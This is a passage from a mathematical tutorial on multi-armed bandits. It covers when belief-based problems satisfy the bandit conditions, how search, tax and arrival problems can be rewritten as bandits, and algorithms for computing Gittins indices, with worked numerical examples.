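The belief can also change when the hidden state does not. Suppose a single stationary target is at location 1 with probability 0.3 and at location 2 with probability 0.7. The robot looks at location 1 with the same sensor, which reads "present". The belief for location 1 rises to $0.285/0.320 \approx 0.89$, so the belief for location 2 drops from 0.7 to 0.11. Location 2 is the idle arm, and its state has changed because the initial belief was not a product of separate beliefs about each location.

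Conversely, a hidden state may change constantly without affecting the belief. Suppose someone flips a coin again before every step, with a known 0.6 chance of heads. The player expects heads with probability 0.6 at every step, however long the coin has been idle. This breaks the second condition, but the belief that matters for the decision doesn't change while the coin is idle. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a problem that fails one of them may still be a bandit.

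A useful check is to compare the player's belief about an idle arm before and after a step, for every possible result from the arm in play. If the belief ever changes, whether or not the result caused the change, the arms as defined are not those of a bandit.

### Rewards for information

A robot that monitors targets may have no reward other than what it learns. Lauri and Ritala measure this by mutual information, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty that comes from an observation. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a variable $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$, it is

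$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

measured in bits. Entropy is 0 when one value is certain, and 1 bit for a fair coin. The mutual information between $X$ and an observation $Z$ is

$$I(X; Z) = H(X) - \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(X \mid Z = z)\big].$$

It is never negative. An individual reading can increase uncertainty, but on average readings do not.

In the target example, the predicted belief for location 1 is 0.34, with an entropy of 0.925 bits. A "present" reading leaves 0.445 bits and an "absent" reading leaves 0.176. These readings have probabilities 0.356 and 0.644, so the average remaining entropy is 0.272 bits and the reward for looking is $0.925 - 0.272 \approx 0.653$ bits. The calculation starts from the predicted belief because the target may move before the reading is taken. An appendix to Mahajan and Teneketzis's chapter gives the equivalent formula $H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$, which is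 usually easier to compute. Here it also gives $0.939 - 0.286 \approx 0.653$ bits.

Taken literally, this reward concerns the whole hidden state, including the idle blocks. To see that it depends only on the played block, note that the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the entropy of a product belief is the sum of the entropies of its factors. Before the reading, the total entropy is

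$$H(\hat b_a) + \sum_{i \ne a} H(b_i),$$

and after it the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[H(b'_a)\big] + \sum_{i \ne a} H(b_i).$$

The idle terms cancel, leaving $I(X_a; Z)$. The reward therefore satisfies the fifth condition, but only because the first four make the belief a product and keep its idle factors fixed. If a single target were in one of two locations, the belief would not be a product, because looking at one location would also reduce uncertainty about the other.

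Mutual information is not a linear function of the belief. Lauri and Ritala point out that this rules out the POMDP algorithms that describe the value function by a list of vectors. The index theorem still allows it, because an arm's reward can be any function of its state that satisfies some mild conditions. In Scully and Terenin's version, it is enough that $\gamma < 1$ and that the rewards are bounded. The reward here is bounded because each step gives at most $\log_2 X$ bits of information about a block with $X$ possible states.

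If the planner replaces the information reward with a penalty at each step equal to the total remaining entropy, idle arms contribute to the penalty and the fifth condition fails. As long as the idle beliefs are frozen, this is a case of the tax problem, so the planner can still turn it into an ordinary bandit.

### The POMDP bandit

The standard model that passes the test is the POMDP bandit, which Krishnamurthy and Bo Wahlberg studied in *Partially Observed Markov Decision Process Multiarmed Bandits* (2009). There are $L$ independent projects, each with a finite set of hidden states. When the player works on project $a$, three things happen:

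1. The project pays a reward $r(x_a)$ that depends on its current state.
2. Its state moves according to a transition matrix $P$.
3. The player receives a noisy observation of the new state.

The other projects keep their states, yield no reward and produce no observations. Krishnamurthy gives all projects the same rewards, transition probabilities and observation probabilities, but only to simplify the notation.

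The five conditions hold almost by definition if the initial beliefs about the projects are independent. The expected reward for working on project $a$ is $\sum_x r(x)\, b_a(x)$, so the player can ignore the hidden states and treat the $L$ beliefs as the arms. Even if the sensor gives no information, the belief about the active project still changes predictably through $P$.

In this model the player's information consists of past actions and observations, but not past rewards. If the player sees the rewards, they are also observations, and the belief update must include them. Suppose a project pays 1 in its good state and 0 in its bad state, stays good with probability 0.9, and turns from bad to good with probability 0.1. The player currently believes it is good with probability 0.3. If the player doesn't see the payment, the probability that the project is good after the next transition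 is 0.34. If the player sees a payment of 1, the project must have been good, so that probability is 0.9.

Observed rewards preserve the bandit structure if each depends only on the played block. They require a small change in the equations, because the reward depends on the old state $x_a$ and the sensor reading on the new state $x'_a$. The modeller can include the previous state in the block, or replace $P_a$ and $O_a$ with one joint probability for the next state and everything the player sees. In either case, the product belief is derived in the same way.

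The simplest case is the Bayesian bandit in which each arm $i$ has a hidden success probability $p_i$ that never changes, even when the arm is played. Each play of arm $i$ gives a success, worth 1, with probability $p_i$, and otherwise a failure, worth 0. This reward is the only observation.

The usual initial belief about $p_i$ is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{s-1}(1-p)^{f-1}$ for two positive numbers $s$ and $f$. A success multiplies this density by $p$ and a failure multiplies it by $1-p$. The belief therefore keeps the same form, with $s$ or $f$ increasing by 1. As Villar and colleagues set it out, the arm moves as follows:

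$$(s, f) \to \begin{cases} (s+1, f) & \text{with probability } \dfrac{s}{s+f}, \\[2mm] (s, f+1) & \text{with probability } \dfrac{f}{s+f}. \end{cases}$$

The expected reward is also $s/(s+f)$. A uniform initial belief corresponds to $(1,1)$, so three successes and one failure give $(4,2)$ and a success probability of 2/3 on the next play. Two counts are enough to describe a belief about a continuous variable, and they do not change while the arm is idle.

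### A checklist and four cases

To test a problem, a modeller can ask six questions:

1. Does each action concern its own block of hidden variables, with no second action on the same block?
2. Does the belief about every idle block stay the same from one step to the next?
3. Does everything that the player sees, including rewards, depend only on the played block?
4. Are the blocks independent in the initial belief?
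5. Does the reward depend only on the played block?
6. Can the player choose any arm at any step, with constant discounting and no deadline?

The first case is a clinical trial in which each arm is a treatment with an unknown success rate. Each patient receives one treatment, and the outcome depends only on that treatment's rate. If the initial belief treats the rates as independent, the trial passes the first five questions as a Bayesian bandit. According to the formulas of Villar and colleagues, approximate dynamic programming for three treatments with a horizon of 100 patients takes about 1.1 billion evaluations, while the index approach takes 4,851 regardless of the number of treatments.

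Real trials may not fit the model so well. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-Arm Clinical Trials* lists the assumptions that the trial never ends and that doctors see each patient's outcome before they treat the next. If outcomes arrive late, a result for one treatment can come in while doctors are giving patients another. The belief about the idle treatment then changes, so the answer to the second question is no. A fixed number of patients sets a deadline, so the trial also fails the sixth question. Villar and colleagues handle the deadline by rewriting the trial as a restless bandit. One can do this by including the time remaining in each arm's state, which then changes whether or not doctors use the treatment.

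Even when a trial meets the requirements, the index rule is optimal only for the stated goal of treating as many patients successfully as possible, with later successes discounted. Villar and colleagues found in simulations that bandit designs assign more patients to the better treatments but have much less statistical power to detect a real difference between treatments.

In the second case, a robot monitors targets that move only when watched. This is the version of Lauri and Ritala's problem in which targets react to the robot's presence. A watched target can follow any two-state Markov chain, because the second condition restricts only unwatched targets. Each reading concerns one location and the reward is mutual information, so the answers to the first five questions are yes if the initial belief treats the locations as independent. However, the target at one location must not affect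 the others. If targets that left one location turned up at the next, watching the first would change the belief about the second.

The problem fails at the sixth question because the robot's movement is limited. Lauri and Ritala drop those limits, which gives a relaxed problem with the structure of a bandit, and they use it to bound the value of the original. The relaxed problem still has a deadline, since they plan over at most six decisions, so the infinite-horizon index theorem does not by itself prove that the highest-index rule is optimal for it.

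Radio channels that fade on their own do not meet the condition in the second question. In *Partially Observable Restless Bandits for Age-Optimal Scheduling over Markov Channels* (2026), a central controller learns a channel's state only when it schedules the corresponding device, but the channel keeps changing between observations. The belief about an unused channel therefore drifts, like the belief about an unwatched moving target, even if the channels are independent and each signal reveals its own channel's state perfectly.

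In the last case, the arms share an unknown parameter. Suppose two arms of a trial are a low and a high dose of the same drug. The drug works with probability 0.5. If it works, the low dose succeeds with probability 0.6 and the high dose with probability 0.8. If it doesn't, both succeed with probability 0.2. Before the trial, the expected success rate of the high dose is 0.5. One success with the low dose raises the probability that the drug works to $0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75$. The expected success rate of the high dose then rises to $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$, although no patient has received it.

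Which condition this problem fails depends on how the modeller writes it. If the hidden variable is whether the drug works, both actions concern the same variable, and the first condition fails. If the hidden variables are the two success rates, the blocks are separate but dependent in the initial belief, and the fourth condition fails. Relabelling the variables cannot remove the dependence, because a result for one dose is still evidence about the other. A shared parameter is harmless only if the player already knows it or if the player's observations give no information about it. If the doctors knew that the drug worked, they would know both success rates, and a result for one dose would no longer change their belief about the other.

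## Rewriting a problem that fails the test

Whether a problem passes the checklist depends partly on how the modeller describes it. A problem that fails may turn out to be a bandit once the modeller redefines each arm's state or reward. Weber's lecture note *Session 4* (2013) mentions searching for a target, taxing waiting jobs and scheduling queues as problems that can be recast this way.

### Searching for one hidden target

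A target sits in one of $k$ cells and never moves. The searcher initially believes it is in cell $i$ with probability $p_i$. At each step the searcher looks in one cell. If the target is in cell $i$, looking there finds it with probability $q_i$, and there are no false alarms. Finding the target at step $t$ earns a reward of $\gamma^t$ and ends the search.

Take three cells with initial probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and detection probabilities 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. A first look in cell 2 fails with probability $1 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities

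$$\frac{0.5}{0.76} \approx 0.658, \qquad \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.76} \approx 0.079, \qquad \frac{0.2}{0.76} \approx 0.263.$$

Cells 1 and 3 were idle, yet their probabilities rose from 0.5 to 0.658 and from 0.2 to 0.263. If these probabilities are the states of the arms, the idle arms are not frozen.

The idle cells change only because of the division by 0.76, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Mahajan and Teneketzis therefore leave the division out. They give each cell an unnormalised weight $u_i$, which starts at $p_i$ and changes only when the searcher looks in that cell:

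$$u_i \to \begin{cases} (1 - q_i)\,u_i & \text{after a failed look in cell } i, \\ u_i & \text{after a look anywhere else.} \end{cases}$$

The weight $u_i$ is the probability, as seen from the start, that the target is in cell $i$ and every look so far has missed it. The sum of the weights, $S$, is the probability that the search is still going on. Dividing $u_i$ by $S$ gives the probability that the target is in cell $i$, given that every look so far has missed it.

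The reward must change too. The search reaches a given step with probability $S$, and a look in cell $a$ then succeeds with probability $(u_a/S)\,q_a$. In the product of the two, $S$ cancels and leaves $u_a q_a$. The expected value of the whole search is therefore

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, u_{a_t}(t)\, q_{a_t}.$$

This is the value of a bandit in which a look in cell $a$ yields a certain reward of $u_a q_a$ and play never stops. The bandit meets all four requirements because the searcher plays one cell at a time and has only one way to search it, idle weights stay fixed, each weight follows its own deterministic rule, and idle cells yield no reward. Until the search ends, the searcher sees only failures, so a policy is just an order of looks. Each order has the same value in both problems, so the same orders are optimal.

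The expected reward falls with each repeated look in a cell, so the best stopping time is one look and the index is $u_i q_i$. The next table shows the highest-index rule applied with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Step | Index of cell 1 | Index of cell 2 | Index of cell 3 | Cell searched | Discounted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 2 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.048 | 0.180 | 1 | 0.180 |
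| 2 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.180 | 3 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.043 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.023 |
| 7 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.012 |

These eight looks find the target with probability 0.929 and contribute 0.764 to the total value of about 0.788. A searcher who always looks in the most likely cell, and breaks the tie at the second look in favour of cell 2, would make the same eight looks in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 2. That order contributes only 0.754.

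In practice the searcher can keep using ordinary probabilities, because dividing every weight by the same $S$ does not change which cell has the largest product. The rule is therefore to search the cell where the next look is most likely to succeed. The unnormalised weights are needed only to prove that this rule is optimal.

The rule is older than the Gittins index. In *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, Clarkson and Lin (2023) credit it to Blackwell, whose result Matula reported in 1964, and trace the bandit formulation to Kelly's comment on Gittins's 1979 paper. In their version, a look in cell $i$ takes time $t_i$ and the searcher minimises the expected time to detection, so the index becomes $u_i q_i / t_i$.

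Clarkson and Lin also study a hider who chooses the probabilities to delay the searcher. A natural choice is to make $p_i$ proportional to $t_i/q_i$, which gives every cell the same index at the start. With the detection probabilities above and looks of equal length, the hider would use about 0.514, 0.257 and 0.229. This choice is often, but not always, optimal. The searcher has an optimal strategy that chooses at random among a few index sequences, which differ only in how they break ties.

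The cells are dependent, since a target in one cell cannot be in another, but this does no harm. A success shows that all the other cells are empty, but it also ends the search. A failure raises the probability of every other cell by the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. In the earlier example of two doses of one drug, a success with the low dose raised the expected success rate of the high dose while the trial was still going on, and there was no common factor to remove.

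False alarms would make the search harder to rewrite. A "present" reading would no longer end the search, and the searcher would need a second action for each cell, such as sending a crew to check. Two sensors, or a cost for moving the sensor, would leave the weights frozen but violate other requirements. A moving target would make the problem a restless bandit.

Unnormalised weights will help if two conditions hold. Every result that lets the process continue must multiply the probabilities of all idle arms by the same factor, and the reward must be proportional to the probability of the arm in play. Mutual information fails the second condition because it is not linear in the probabilities, so $S$ does not cancel.

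### Charges on idle arms

In the tax problem, an idle arm in state $x$ incurs a charge $T(x)$ per step, and the active arm incurs none. Rearranging the total charge gives the reward that turns this problem into an ordinary bandit.

A charge of $T$ at every step from now on has a discounted total of $T/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose that the player pays this total in advance for every arm, as if all of them would stay idle forever. Playing an arm in state $x$ then has two effects:

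1. The charge $T(x)$ stops at once, so the player gets back $T(x)/(1-\gamma)$.
2. The arm moves to a new state $x'$. From the next step on, its charge is $T(x')$, so the player must pay in advance an amount whose expected present value is $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[T(x')]/(1-\gamma)$.

The reward for playing the arm is the difference:

$$r(x) = \frac{T(x) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[T(x')]}{1 - \gamma}.$$

If the player plays the same arm again at the next step, the player immediately gets the new advance payment back, so the bookkeeping is still correct. The total expected charge equals the initial advance payment minus the expected discounted rewards. The player cannot affect the initial payment, so minimising the expected charge is the same as maximising the expected discounted rewards.

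The two jobs in the earlier example each needed one play, and waiting cost 1 per step for job A and 2 for job B. At $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing A earns a reward of 10 and finishing B earns 20. The advance payment is 30. Finishing B first earns $20 + 0.9 \times 10 = 29$, which leaves a charge of 1. Finishing A first earns 28, which leaves a charge of 2.

The formula also covers jobs whose cost rises before they are done. Job C costs 1 per step while it waits untouched, 4 per step while it waits half finished, and nothing once complete. Its first play has reward $(1 - 0.9 \times 4)/0.1 = -26$ and its second has reward 40. Making both plays gives the best ratio, so C's index is $(-26 + 36)/1.9 \approx 5.26$. Job A has index 10, so it should go before C. The total discounted costs confirm this, at 1 for the order A, C, C; 1.9 for C, C, A; and 4.6 for C, A, C.

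A negative reward causes no difficulty. One arm is played at every step, so adding the same constant to every reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

Weber describes this rewriting as paying on entry and collecting a refund on exit. Whittle (2005), in *Tax Problems in the Undiscounted Case*, derives a version in continuous time, and credits Varaiya and colleagues (1985) with linking the tax and bandit problems. In Whittle's model a job costs money until it is complete, even while the machine is working on it. In discrete time, that convention changes the reward to

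$$\frac{\gamma\,\big(T(x) - \mathbb{E}[T(x')]\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

This second formula applies to a robot that is penalized at every step by the total entropy of its beliefs. Here $T$ is the entropy of the belief about one location. If the targets never move, the expected fall in entropy from a look is the mutual information between the target and the reading. The penalty problem is then the same as the problem with an information reward, apart from a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If a target can move while the robot watches it, the two problems differ, because the movement also changes the entropy.

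The rewrite works when the total charge is the sum of one charge per arm, and each arm's charge stays constant while the arm is idle. It also works when idle arms earn a reward, since a reward is a negative charge. It fails if the charge depends on a combination of arms, such as a penalty for only the worst location. It also fails if an arm's charge rises while it waits, as it would for food that spoils faster the longer it is left.

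### Arms with several operating modes

For superprocesses, the arms with internal choices, an index rule is still optimal if each arm has one way of running it that is always best. To make this precise, suppose that the player must pay a rent $\mu$ for every play. For a fixed way of running the arm, the largest expected profit is

$$L(\mu) = \max_{\tau \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\tau - 1} \gamma^n \big(r(x(n)) - \mu\big)\right],$$

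where $\tau = 0$ means not playing at all. The rent stands for whatever the player gives up elsewhere by spending a step on this arm. It is equivalent to a retirement reward of $\mu/(1-\gamma)$, which each play postpones by one step.

One way of running the arm dominates another if its $L(\mu)$ is at least as large for every rent $\mu$. If one way dominates all the others, the player can always use it without losing anything. Mahajan and Teneketzis call the arm run this way a dominating machine. When every arm has a dominating machine, the player chooses only which arm to play, and the problem is an ordinary bandit.

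Suppose a search sensor has two modes that each take one step and carry no extra penalty. The mode with the higher detection probability dominates, because after any number of looks it is at least as likely to have found the target, so the searcher can discard the other.

Now suppose the more accurate mode is slower. A cell has weight 0.5. A fast look takes one step and detects the target with probability 0.5. A slow look takes two steps, detects the target with probability 0.9, and yields any reward at the second step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a fast look is worth 0.25 before rent and a slow look is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.405$.

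| Rent per step | Profit from one fast look | Profit from one slow look |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

Further looks would lose money at both rents. The slow mode is therefore better at a rent of 0.15 and the fast mode at 0.20, so neither mode dominates, and the right choice depends on how promising the other cells are. Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin (2018), in *Fast or Slow*, study how to minimise the expected time to detection in this kind of search. They find that Gittins indices solve the problem when each location has one mode, but that an optimal policy is generally hard to obtain when there are two.

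The same trouble appears in the box-opening problem if the player may take a box without opening it, a variant that Doval studies in *Pandoras box*. The earlier box costs 1 to open and holds 14 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise, so taking it unopened is worth 7 on average. If the player has an alternative worth $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 14, opening the box first is worth $7 + \alpha/2 - 1 = 6 + \alpha/2$. So taking the box unopened is best when $\alpha$ is below 2, opening it is best between 2 and 12, and keeping the alternative is best above 12.

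Dominating modes are rare because modes usually differ in a trade-off, such as speed against accuracy or cost against information, and which mode is better depends on the value of the player's other options. Scully and Terenin report that the problem with optional opening is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. They also describe a weaker condition, called local approximation. When it holds, the player can commit to one mode for each arm, follow the indices, and be guaranteed at least a fixed fraction of the optimal value. Many arms without a dominating mode satisfy local approximation.

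A practitioner can test each arm separately by finding the best action in every state for a range of rents. The best mode may differ between states, but within a state it must stay the same as the rent rises, until the rent is high enough that the player stops playing. A single switch between modes, as in the table, rules out a dominating mode.

### Arms that arrive during play

Playing the arm with the highest index remains optimal when new arms arrive, provided the arrivals don't depend on past choices and have the same distribution at every step. Whittle (2009) recounts in *Bandit and tax processes* how his 1980 proof of the index theorem was later generalised to arriving arms and to the tax problem.

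An arrival at a known time can make the index rule suboptimal. Suppose that job A yields 0 on its first play and 10 on its second, job B yields 4 on its only play, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The indices are $9/1.9 \approx 4.74$ for A and 4 for B, so the rule plays A at step 0. At step 1 a new job arrives that yields 100 on its only play, and the rule plays it next, then A, then B. The total discounted reward is $0 + 90 + 8.1 + 2.9 \approx 101.0$. Playing B first, then the new job, then A twice gives $4 + 90 + 0 + 7.3 \approx 101.3$.

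The index of A is calculated as if its reward of 10 can follow immediately after the first play. At step 0 the player knows that an interruption is coming and that there will be no more after step 1. The player therefore does better to play B first, because B has nothing to interrupt. When arrivals have the same distribution at every step, interruptions are equally likely whenever the player starts A, so there is no reason to delay A to avoid them.

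The arrival of new arms may also depend on which arm is played. Suppose that project D has a reward of 1 and leads to a follow-up project with a reward of 10, while project E has a reward of 5. If we count only D's own reward, its index is 1, so E goes first and the discounted total is $5 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 14$. If we count the follow-up as part of D, its index is $(1 + 9)/1.9 \approx 5.26$, so D goes first and the total is $1 + 9 + 4.05 = 14.05$.

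A model of this kind is a branching bandit, in which playing an arm can replace it with several new ones. Weber gives the example of a queue where the server cannot interrupt a job, so more new jobs can arrive during a longer one. The index theorem still holds for branching bandits if an arm's index includes the rewards and playing time of its descendants. But Scully and Terenin note that the known proofs need stronger assumptions than the ordinary theorem. One version for discounted rewards requires each arm to have finitely many states.

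When arriving jobs also incur charges, the player can ignore the advance payments on entry and maximise the refunds, because the player doesn't control when jobs arrive. Whittle points out that an unfinished job keeps costing money, unlike an unprofitable arm in an ordinary bandit, which the player can leave idle forever at no cost. To keep the long-run average cost finite, work must arrive more slowly than the machine can complete it.

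Whether arrivals are harmless depends on what helps predict the next one. If neither the time nor any past or present choice helps, the ordinary index is enough. If only the arm now in play helps, the problem may be a branching bandit. If arrivals follow a timetable or depend on choices made long ago, neither rewrite is available.

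## Computing the Gittins index of a belief

In the examples so far, we could find the best stopping time by inspection. When an arm's state is a belief, each play can lead to several new beliefs, and a stopping time has to specify whether to stop at each of them. Most methods therefore start from a second definition of the index, in which the player chooses between playing the arm and giving it up for a lump sum.

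### Two definitions of the index

The first definition is the ratio given earlier: the highest discounted reward per unit of discounted time over all stopping times $\tau \ge 1$. For the second, offer the player a retirement reward $M$ for giving up the arm for good. The value of an arm in state $x$ with this offer open satisfies

$$V(x, M) = \max\Big\{ M,\;\; r(x) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(x', M)\big] \Big\}.$$

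The player does better to play when the lump sum $M$ is small and to retire when it is large. Let $M(x)$ be the smallest lump sum at which retiring at once is optimal. Then $G(x) = (1-\gamma)\,M(x)$.

To see why, suppose the player plays until $\tau$ and then retires. This is worth $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{n<\tau} \gamma^n r(x(n))\big] + M\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$. Retiring at once is optimal exactly when no $\tau$ makes this larger than $M$, so that

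$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n<\tau} \gamma^n r(x(n))\Big] \;\le\; M\,\big(1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\big) \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,M\;\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n<\tau} \gamma^n\Big] \quad \text{for every } \tau \ge 1.$$

The equality holds because $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} = (1-\gamma^\tau)/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing by the last expectation shows that $(1-\gamma)M$ must be at least every ratio in the first definition. For the smallest such $M$, $(1-\gamma)M$ equals the largest ratio, which is $G(x)$.

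The factor $1-\gamma$ converts between a lump sum and a rate. A reward of $\lambda$ at every step forever is worth $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ today, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a rate of 0.8 is equivalent to a lump sum of 8. Authors differ on which they call the index. Krishnamurthy uses the lump sum, while Mahajan and Teneketzis use the rate, although they call it a retirement reward. Both rank the arms of a bandit in the same order, but they differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so one arm's lump-sum index can't be compared directly with another arm's rate index.

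The rent from the test for dominating modes also equals the Gittins index. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński, 2026) describes the index as the highest price per play worth paying to continue.

The second definition is useful for computation because, as $M$ grows, the optimal choice switches from playing to retiring only once. Raising $M$ by 1 adds 1 to the value of retiring immediately, but only $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] \le \gamma$ to the value of a plan that plays at least once first. Retiring therefore becomes better than playing at some $M$ and remains better for all larger $M$.

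### An arm that is good or bad

Suppose an arm is good with probability $p$ and bad otherwise. A good arm pays 1 on every play, and a bad arm always pays 0. The first payment reveals which type the arm is, so the player's belief that it is good moves from $p$ to 1 or 0 after one play.

The best stopping time is to stop after a payment of 0 and to continue forever after a payment of 1. Further plays of a bad arm would add time without reward, and no arm can do better than 1 per play. The expected discounted reward is $p/(1-\gamma)$. The expected discounted time is 1 for the first play plus $p\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for the later ones. The index is the ratio of the two:

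$$G(p) = \frac{p/(1-\gamma)}{1 + p\gamma/(1-\gamma)} = \frac{p}{1 - \gamma + \gamma p}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $0.5/0.55 \approx 0.909$.

The retirement reward $M$ leads to the same result. A player who tries the arm gets a total of 10 if it is good. If it is bad, the player gets nothing at first and retires one step later, which is worth $0.9M$. Trying and retiring are equally good when $M = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9M$, so $M = 5/0.55 \approx 9.09$. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.909.

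Suppose the other available arm is known to pay 0.8 on every play. A one-step greedy policy compares 0.8 with an expected 0.5, chooses the known arm every time, and earns 8. The highest-index rule compares 0.8 with 0.909 and tries the unknown arm first. With probability 1/2 it earns 10, and otherwise it switches to the known arm after one play and earns $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, for an average of 8.6. If the known arm pays 0.95 instead, trying the unknown arm first earns about 9.28 on average, which is less than the 9.5 from always playing the known arm.

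The index depends strongly on the discount factor:

| Probability that the arm is good | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.526 | 0.917 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm that is probably bad is still worth trying before settling for a guaranteed 0.9 per play. The trial takes one step, and if the arm is good, the gain from its higher reward accumulates over a discounted future equivalent to about a hundred steps.

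### Arms with finitely many states

When an arm has $m$ states and the player knows its rewards and transition probabilities, a computer can find the exact index of every state. Varaiya, Walrand and Buyukkoc proposed a largest-index-first method, which ranks the states from the highest index down:

1. Rank the state with the largest reward first. Its index is that reward, because no average of rewards can exceed the largest one.
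2. For each unranked state, suppose that the player plays once and then continues for as long as the arm is in a ranked state. Compute the expected discounted reward and the expected discounted time.
3. Rank the state with the largest ratio next. The ratio is its index.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every state has a rank.

The method works because the best stopping time from a state is the first time the index falls below its starting value. The index of the next state in the ranking can therefore be computed using only that state and the states ranked above it.

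Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, illustrate the main algorithms on this arm, with $\gamma = 0.75$:

| State | Reward | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 21.25 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20.37 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 13.24 |

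State 3 ranks first, with an index of 30. From state 1, the arm moves to state 3 with probability 0.8, so the reward is $16 + 0.75 \times 0.8 \times 30 = 34$ and the time is $1 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, for a ratio of 21.25. The same calculation gives ratios of 19.77 for state 2 and 4 for state 4, so state 1 ranks second. Once states 1 and 3 are ranked, the ratio for state 2 rises to 20.37, and state 4 ranks last. State 1 ranks above state 2, even though its immediate reward is smaller, because it usually leads to state 3.

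Step 2 requires solving two systems of linear equations in every round, which adds up to about $m^4/3$ arithmetic operations. Sonin's state-elimination method avoids solving them afresh by removing each state from the arm after ranking it and adding its reward and time to the states that lead into it. In the example, state 1 has a reward of 34 and a time of 1.6 after state 3 is removed. The full ranking takes about $\frac{2}{3}m^3$ operations, and the operation counts for methods by Denardo, Park and Rothblum and by Niño-Mora have the same leading term. With 1,000 states, this reduces the count from about 330 billion operations to 670 million.

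Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, gave the first method whose running time grows more slowly than $m^3$. Successive rounds differ in how they treat a single state, so a standard formula can update the previous solution with little computation. The method replaces some of these updates with larger linear systems, which can be solved using fast matrix multiplication. The total running time is $O(m^{2.5286})$ with the fastest multiplication algorithm known at the time. Their program took less than a second for 1,000 states and less than ten minutes for 15,000. These times include a test that matters only for arms that change while idle.

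When there are several arms, some indices don't need to be computed. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum noted that if one arm's index never drops below some level, the player will never play another arm in a state whose index is below that level. Chakravorty and Mahajan apply this to three arms with four states each. The third arm's lowest index is 19.11, so three of the twelve indices are never needed, including the 13.24 in the table.

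### Finding the index of a single state

If an arm has too many states to rank, the player can compute the index of only the arm's current state. The indices of idle arms do not change, so after the first step the player computes just one new index per step.

Katehakis and Veinott's restart method finds the index of a state $a$ without any search over lump sums:

1. In every state, give the player two options, which are to continue from there or to jump back to $a$ and play from $a$ at once.
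2. Solve the resulting decision problem,
$$v(x) = \max\Big\{ r(x) + \gamma \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, v(y),\;\; r(a) + \gamma \sum_y P(y \mid a)\, v(y) \Big\}.$$
3. The index of $a$ is $(1-\gamma)\,v(a)$.

At the critical lump sum $M(a)$, retiring is worth as much as playing on from $a$. The method can therefore replace the offer of $M(a)$, which is unknown, with an offer to start again from $a$. For state 2 in the example, solving the problem gives $v(2) = 81.49$, so the index is $0.25 \times 81.49 \approx 20.37$. Restarting from state 2 is worthwhile in state 4, where the index is lower, but not in states 1 and 3.

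The other common method is bisection on the retirement reward, which Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, presents under the name of calibration:

1. Start with an interval that contains the index. The state's own reward can serve as the lower end and the arm's largest reward as the upper end.
2. Take the midpoint $\lambda$, set $M = \lambda/(1-\gamma)$, and solve the problem of when to retire.
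3. If playing beats retiring in the current state, the index is above $\lambda$, so move the lower end up to $\lambda$. Otherwise move the upper end down to $\lambda$.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough.

For state 2 the interval runs from 19 to 30. The first midpoint is 24.5, which corresponds to a lump sum of 98. Playing from state 2 with the option to take that lump sum later is worth only 92.9, so the index lies below 24.5. Each round halves the interval, and fourteen rounds bring its length below 0.001.

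| Method | Result | Cost for an arm with $m$ states |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-index-first | All indices | about $m^4/3$ operations |
| State elimination | All indices | about $\frac{2}{3}m^3$ operations |
| Gast and colleagues | All indices | $O(m^{2.5286})$ operations |
| Restart | One index | One decision problem with two actions |
| Bisection | One index | One stopping problem for each halving |

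### Value iteration over beliefs

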